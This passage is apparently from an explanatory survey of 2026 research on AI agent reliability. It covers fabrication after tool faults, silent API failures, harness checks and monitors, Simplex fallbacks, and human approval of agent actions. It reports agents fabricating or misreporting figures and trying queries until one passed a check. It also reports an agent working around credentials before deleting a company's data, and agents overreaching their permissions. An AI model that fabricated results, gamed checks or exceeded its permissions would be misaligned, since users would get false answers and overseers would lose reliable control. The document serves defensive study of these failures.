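*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents were given working tools that were then deliberately broken. The test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. It can inject nine kinds of fault, such as a timeout, denied access or a result with some rows missing. Retrying clears temporary faults half the time and never clears lasting ones. Each of the 30 tasks has another route to the right answer.

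The researchers compared the final answers from 2,100 faulted runs with the correct answers. They called an answer fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
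| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15% of runs and failed honestly in 78%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38% of runs and failed honestly in 22%. In one run with partial data, the agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The fabrication rate for data that really was incomplete is probably higher than 38%, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's output contained nothing the fault could change.

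The researchers broke the same call in three ways to confirm that the content of the reply was responsible for the fabrication. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, 20% after an empty one and 16% after an explicit refusal. They also rarely questioned incomplete or garbled data. In 91% of the runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

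An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it on partial data (38% before, 40% after). A monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication to 10.8%. It used code to compare the numbers in the final answer with the tools' outputs, and a stronger language model to supervise the agent's steps. On partial data, fabrication fell only to 32%, because when the agent receives half the rows, their sum is still consistent with the tool's output.

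More persistence isn't always better. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success after refused access rose from 10% to 82%. Changing permissions was a legitimate repair in this test, but elsewhere someone may have set them deliberately. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data also began by working around a problem with its credentials.

### Noticing a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice a fault separately from whether they recover from it. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks in areas such as file management, trading and travel booking, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, the software injected one fault partway through. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed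 by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another language model, which was not told which trials had faults, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported one in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call succeeded, so some of the reports in the wrong-value trials had nothing to do with the fault. If 26.8% of agents would have reported a problem anyway, the wrong value prompted a report from only about 44% of the rest ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)).

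Kraishan also told two of the models to check after every call that the result was as expected. This did not improve their detection of quiet faults, which was 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Kraishan found that models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same family. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning increased fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, which seems to conflict with Kraishan's result. But they compared the same agents with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared differently trained models and had only three pairs.

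Agents that received a wrong value still left the simulated system in the expected state about as often as usual (60.4%, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task). This measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong bank balance and passes it on, the bank's system is unchanged, but the customer has a wrong figure.

### Public services that ignore part of a request

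Kraishan planted the wrong values, but ordinary services return them too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces that let programs request data from a service) by sending each one requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven answered at least one of these requests with a normal-looking result and a success code.

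Ten APIs ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record. For example, ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page size returned fewer records than requested without an error. Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo.

An agent can easily make such a mistake if the documentation is wrong. Seven models received documentation for nine of these APIs with one filter name altered in each, and they reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. With the right documentation, they were correct in 92.1% of runs.

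### Checking a count without knowing the answer

The researchers' remedy, SilentGuard, is part of the harness, which runs an agent's tool calls. It can test a count without knowing the right number. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or doesn't, so on a working API:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose an agent asks how many tumour samples passed quality control, and the API reports N records. The harness sends two extra queries, one for tumour samples that did not pass and one for all tumour samples.

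| Query | Working API | API that ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour samples that passed | 45 | 120 |
| Tumour samples that did not pass | 75 | 120 |
| All tumour samples | 120 | 120 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes, 45 + 75 = 120 | No, 120 + 120 = 240 |

The reply "120" looks normal by itself, but the extra queries reveal the problem. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the request, so a question with three conditions needs six extra queries.

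This check assumes that every sample has a quality result. If five samples have none, the API may correctly report 45 and 70, which add up to only 115, and the check raises a false alarm. The check can also miss a consistent mistake. If the API counts "passed with warnings" as "passed", it might report 52 and 68, which still add up to 120.

### Warning the model or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on a failed check. Seven open-weight models counted matching records in a 400-record catalogue whose software had one of six faults. The faults persisted, so repeating a query returned the same wrong number.

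| What the harness does | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warns the model | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warns the model, and the prompt lets it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The warning had little effect on the answers, even though the models processed it. In tests with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They apparently treated giving a number as part of the task. Permission to abstain helped a lot on average, but some models still gave wrong answers in up to 59% of runs. When the number was withheld, no model gave wrong answers in more than 4% of runs.

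Blocking works only if the decision to block is based on good evidence. When the harness used another language model, called a judge, to decide which results to block, 70.8% of answers were still wrong if the judge was not given the extra counts, compared with 6.1% if it was.

The harness also has to hide the failed count from the agent. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible. Wrong answers rose to 8.8%, often because agents tried different queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

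Newer models also gave wrong counts. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89% of faulted runs without protection and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. A warning reduced wrong answers to 11% for Sol, but left them at 54% for Terra and 63% for Luna. A team that relies on warnings would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. For every 100 faulted runs, it avoided 72.3 wrong answers and lost 14.0 correct ones. It is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good (14.0 / 72.3 ≈ 0.19). Most uses would meet this condition. On fault-free tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with or without it.

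The trade-off was worse for faults the check was not designed for. On six kinds of fault that the researchers invented after finishing the design, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%, so about one correct answer was lost for every two wrong answers avoided.

The researchers also tried having the harness repair a failed count by recalculating it another way. This gave the right number in 57.3% of runs with the original faults. But with the new faults, 49 of 216 tasks ended with a wrong number that the harness had marked as verified. This is worse than an unmarked wrong number because a user has less reason to question it.

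SilentGuard helped agents recover on the nine real APIs with altered documentation, where correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a simpler check, which compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects unknown names before the call. The agent gets an error and a list of valid names, so it can correct a request that would otherwise have failed silently.

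### How false alarms change the decision

The judge that saw the extra counts flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones. Whether a team can trust its alarms depends on how common faults are:

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of runs with a fault, d is the share of faulted runs that the judge flags, and f is the share of fault-free runs that it flags.

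| Faulted runs in every 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,060 | 1,043 | 66% |
| 500 | 412 | 1,321 | 24% |
| 100 | 82 | 1,376 | 5.6% |

If one run in a hundred is faulty, a harness that withholds every flagged result would discard 1,376 good results to stop 82 bad ones. The same judge could block too many good results from a reliable service but still be reasonable to use with an unreliable one. The survey of APIs shows that services mishandle plausible mistakes, but not how often agents make them, so it doesn't settle which case is typical.

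SilentGuard withholds a result that fails an exact check, such as one on the sum of two counts. If the result fails a check learned from past results, SilentGuard normally only warns. It withholds the result only if the learned check's estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less. It estimates this rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good results on which the check has held, so the check must have held on at least 98 good results. No learned check in the experiments had held on that many.

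SilentGuard optimistically assumes that exact checks never raise false alarms. The sum-of-counts check raised none in 25 live queries or in replays of the queries behind 49 correct answers. But with 74 trials, a false-alarm rate of up to about 4% is still plausible. If the rate were 4% and one run in a hundred were faulty, only about one alarm in five would be correct, even if the check caught every fault.

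In an early version of their monitor, Kaynar and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so they replaced most of its judgments with code. They also let the agent revise a rejected answer once, so that a false alarm would not discard a correct answer.

### Choosing a response

A team should decide in advance how to respond if each assumption fails, because the right response depends on how reliable the check is, whether anyone can undo the action, and what happens while the system waits.

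| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The check is often wrong, and the recipient can investigate | The model or person carries on regardless |
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary, and repeating the request does no harm | The agent pays or books twice |
| Withhold the result | A reliable check failed, and a wrong answer is worse than none | Users get no answer |
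| Switch to a simpler fallback | The system must keep working, and the fallback doesn't need the broken assumption | The fallback fails for the same reason |
| Ask a person | Requests are rare, and the person has the time and information to judge | People approve out of habit or fall behind |
| Stop | Nothing is half-finished, and waiting is safe | Work stays incomplete, or the stopped system is itself a hazard |

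For the fever model, a reading of 98.6 fails a reliable range check, so the software should withhold the score and prompt a nurse to measure again. A small rise in the ward's average temperature could come from a worn probe or a flu outbreak, so in that case the software should only issue a warning.

Retrying suits short interruptions. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of two retries succeeds 75% of the time. In a benchmark with faults that affected only the first call, Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice succeeded in 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But when faults lasted, sending every call twice left almost as many wrong answers as no protection. It also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

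An error message doesn't prove that an action had no effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after a server has begun or completed the work. If the lost reply concerned a payment, a retry may charge the customer again. Looking up the payment first is safer, but some systems are slow to show changes, so the lookup can miss a payment that went through. A service can prevent duplicates by storing an identifier for each request and recognising repeats. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, an agent can't add this protection itself if the service lacks it.

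### A simple backup

Control engineers have long used a design called the Simplex architecture to run software they can't fully verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler backup that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. The high-performance controller can be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety mechanism doesn't get harder to verify as this controller grows more complex, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the controller's internals.

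The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. For a car that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate a, with a monitor that checks every T seconds, the switch has to happen at a distance of at least:

vT + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, can travel 10 metres before the next check and another 40 while braking, for a total of 50 metres. On ice, where braking might reach only 1 metre per second squared, the total is 210 metres. A monitor set to switch to the backup at 50 metres would then switch too late, so the backup's guarantee depends on an assumption about the road.

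Engineers must also decide when to switch back from the backup controller. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently, even after a false alarm, and the better controller's performance is lost. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that can return control to a neural network and retrain the network while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so engineers can use more powerful backups.

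*GURU* (2026) adapts the design to AI agents in engineering and operations. The agents do the work, validated conventional programs such as solvers are the backup, and a rules engine chooses between them. This suits tasks that have a trusted way to calculate the answer. An agent that writes a market report has no such backup, so the best fallback may be last month's report with its date clearly marked.

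A backup must not depend on the assumption that failed. If a hospital's thermometers have switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, replacing the fever model with the rule "38 or above means fever" won't help. Anyone can verify that rule, but it would also report a fever in every patient. A nurse's examination would be a better backup because it doesn't use the thermometer's number.

After its outage in November 2025, Cloudflare adopted a set order of fallbacks. If its software can't read a new configuration file, it keeps using the last good one where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise, each product either lets traffic through with reduced functions ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"), depending on what engineers chose for it in advance. An old file is usually a good choice for a few hours, but if nobody notices that updates have stopped, it can go badly out of date,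 like the table in Google's app store that went six months without an update.

### How carefully people review an agent's requests

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how well this works. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

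An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People rejected only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The classifier also isn't affected by fatigue.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace most approval requests by default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so it is unclear how much useful work it interrupts. But figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of these are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to scrutinise larger decisions.

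*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the others, 67% said the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace reviewing the action, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code. The developers reported their own behavior, so these figures may understate careless approval.

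Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help them block an AI agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent tried to act. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. People who judged every action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more of the overreach.

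Yan's participants still caught a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People are worse at watching for rare failures, as the NTSB noted after the Tempe crash. The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

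Better approval requests might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not contain enough information for a sensible decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so a list of the files it would delete would be more useful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend making clear whether an action is reversible, and not treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may just be tired.

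These results favour asking people rarely, and only about decisions they can understand. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, something has probably gone wrong, and the user has not had to approve 50 routine requests first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone also has to be free to answer, and Waymo's remote staff were not during the San Francisco power cut.

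### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is safe only if the system can stay where it is. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Switching off the controls would have killed the pilot, so the backup needed a manoeuvre that led to stable flight.

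A car can stop, but the safest place to stop varies. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco should have stayed where it was after its collision, but staying on a railway crossing could be fatal. The monitor that chooses a fallback therefore needs reliable information about the car's situation, and some of that information may come from the component that has just failed.

An agent that stops halfway through a task can also cause damage. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new database and deletes the old copy of each record after transferring it. If it stops after 600 of 1,000 records, neither database is complete, and other programs may report missing customers. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lists partial changes and irreversible messages among the results of faults in agents' work.

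One way to clean up is to run a compensating action for each completed step, such as cancelling a hotel booking after the flight booking fails. The compensating action can also fail, for example if the agent lacks permission to cancel or the hotel keeps a fee. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against relying on a language model to work out the compensating action, because the model can hallucinate the action or the details needed to run it. Research on such recovery is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

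Avoiding half-finished work is often easier than undoing it. Atomix groups the changes that belong together and makes them final only when the group is complete and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This prevents an irreversible action from happening too early, provided someone has correctly classified it as irreversible. Even without such software, an agent can do the irreversible step last. For example, the agent that overspent its travel budget could have booked the refundable hotel first and checked the total before buying a non-refundable flight.
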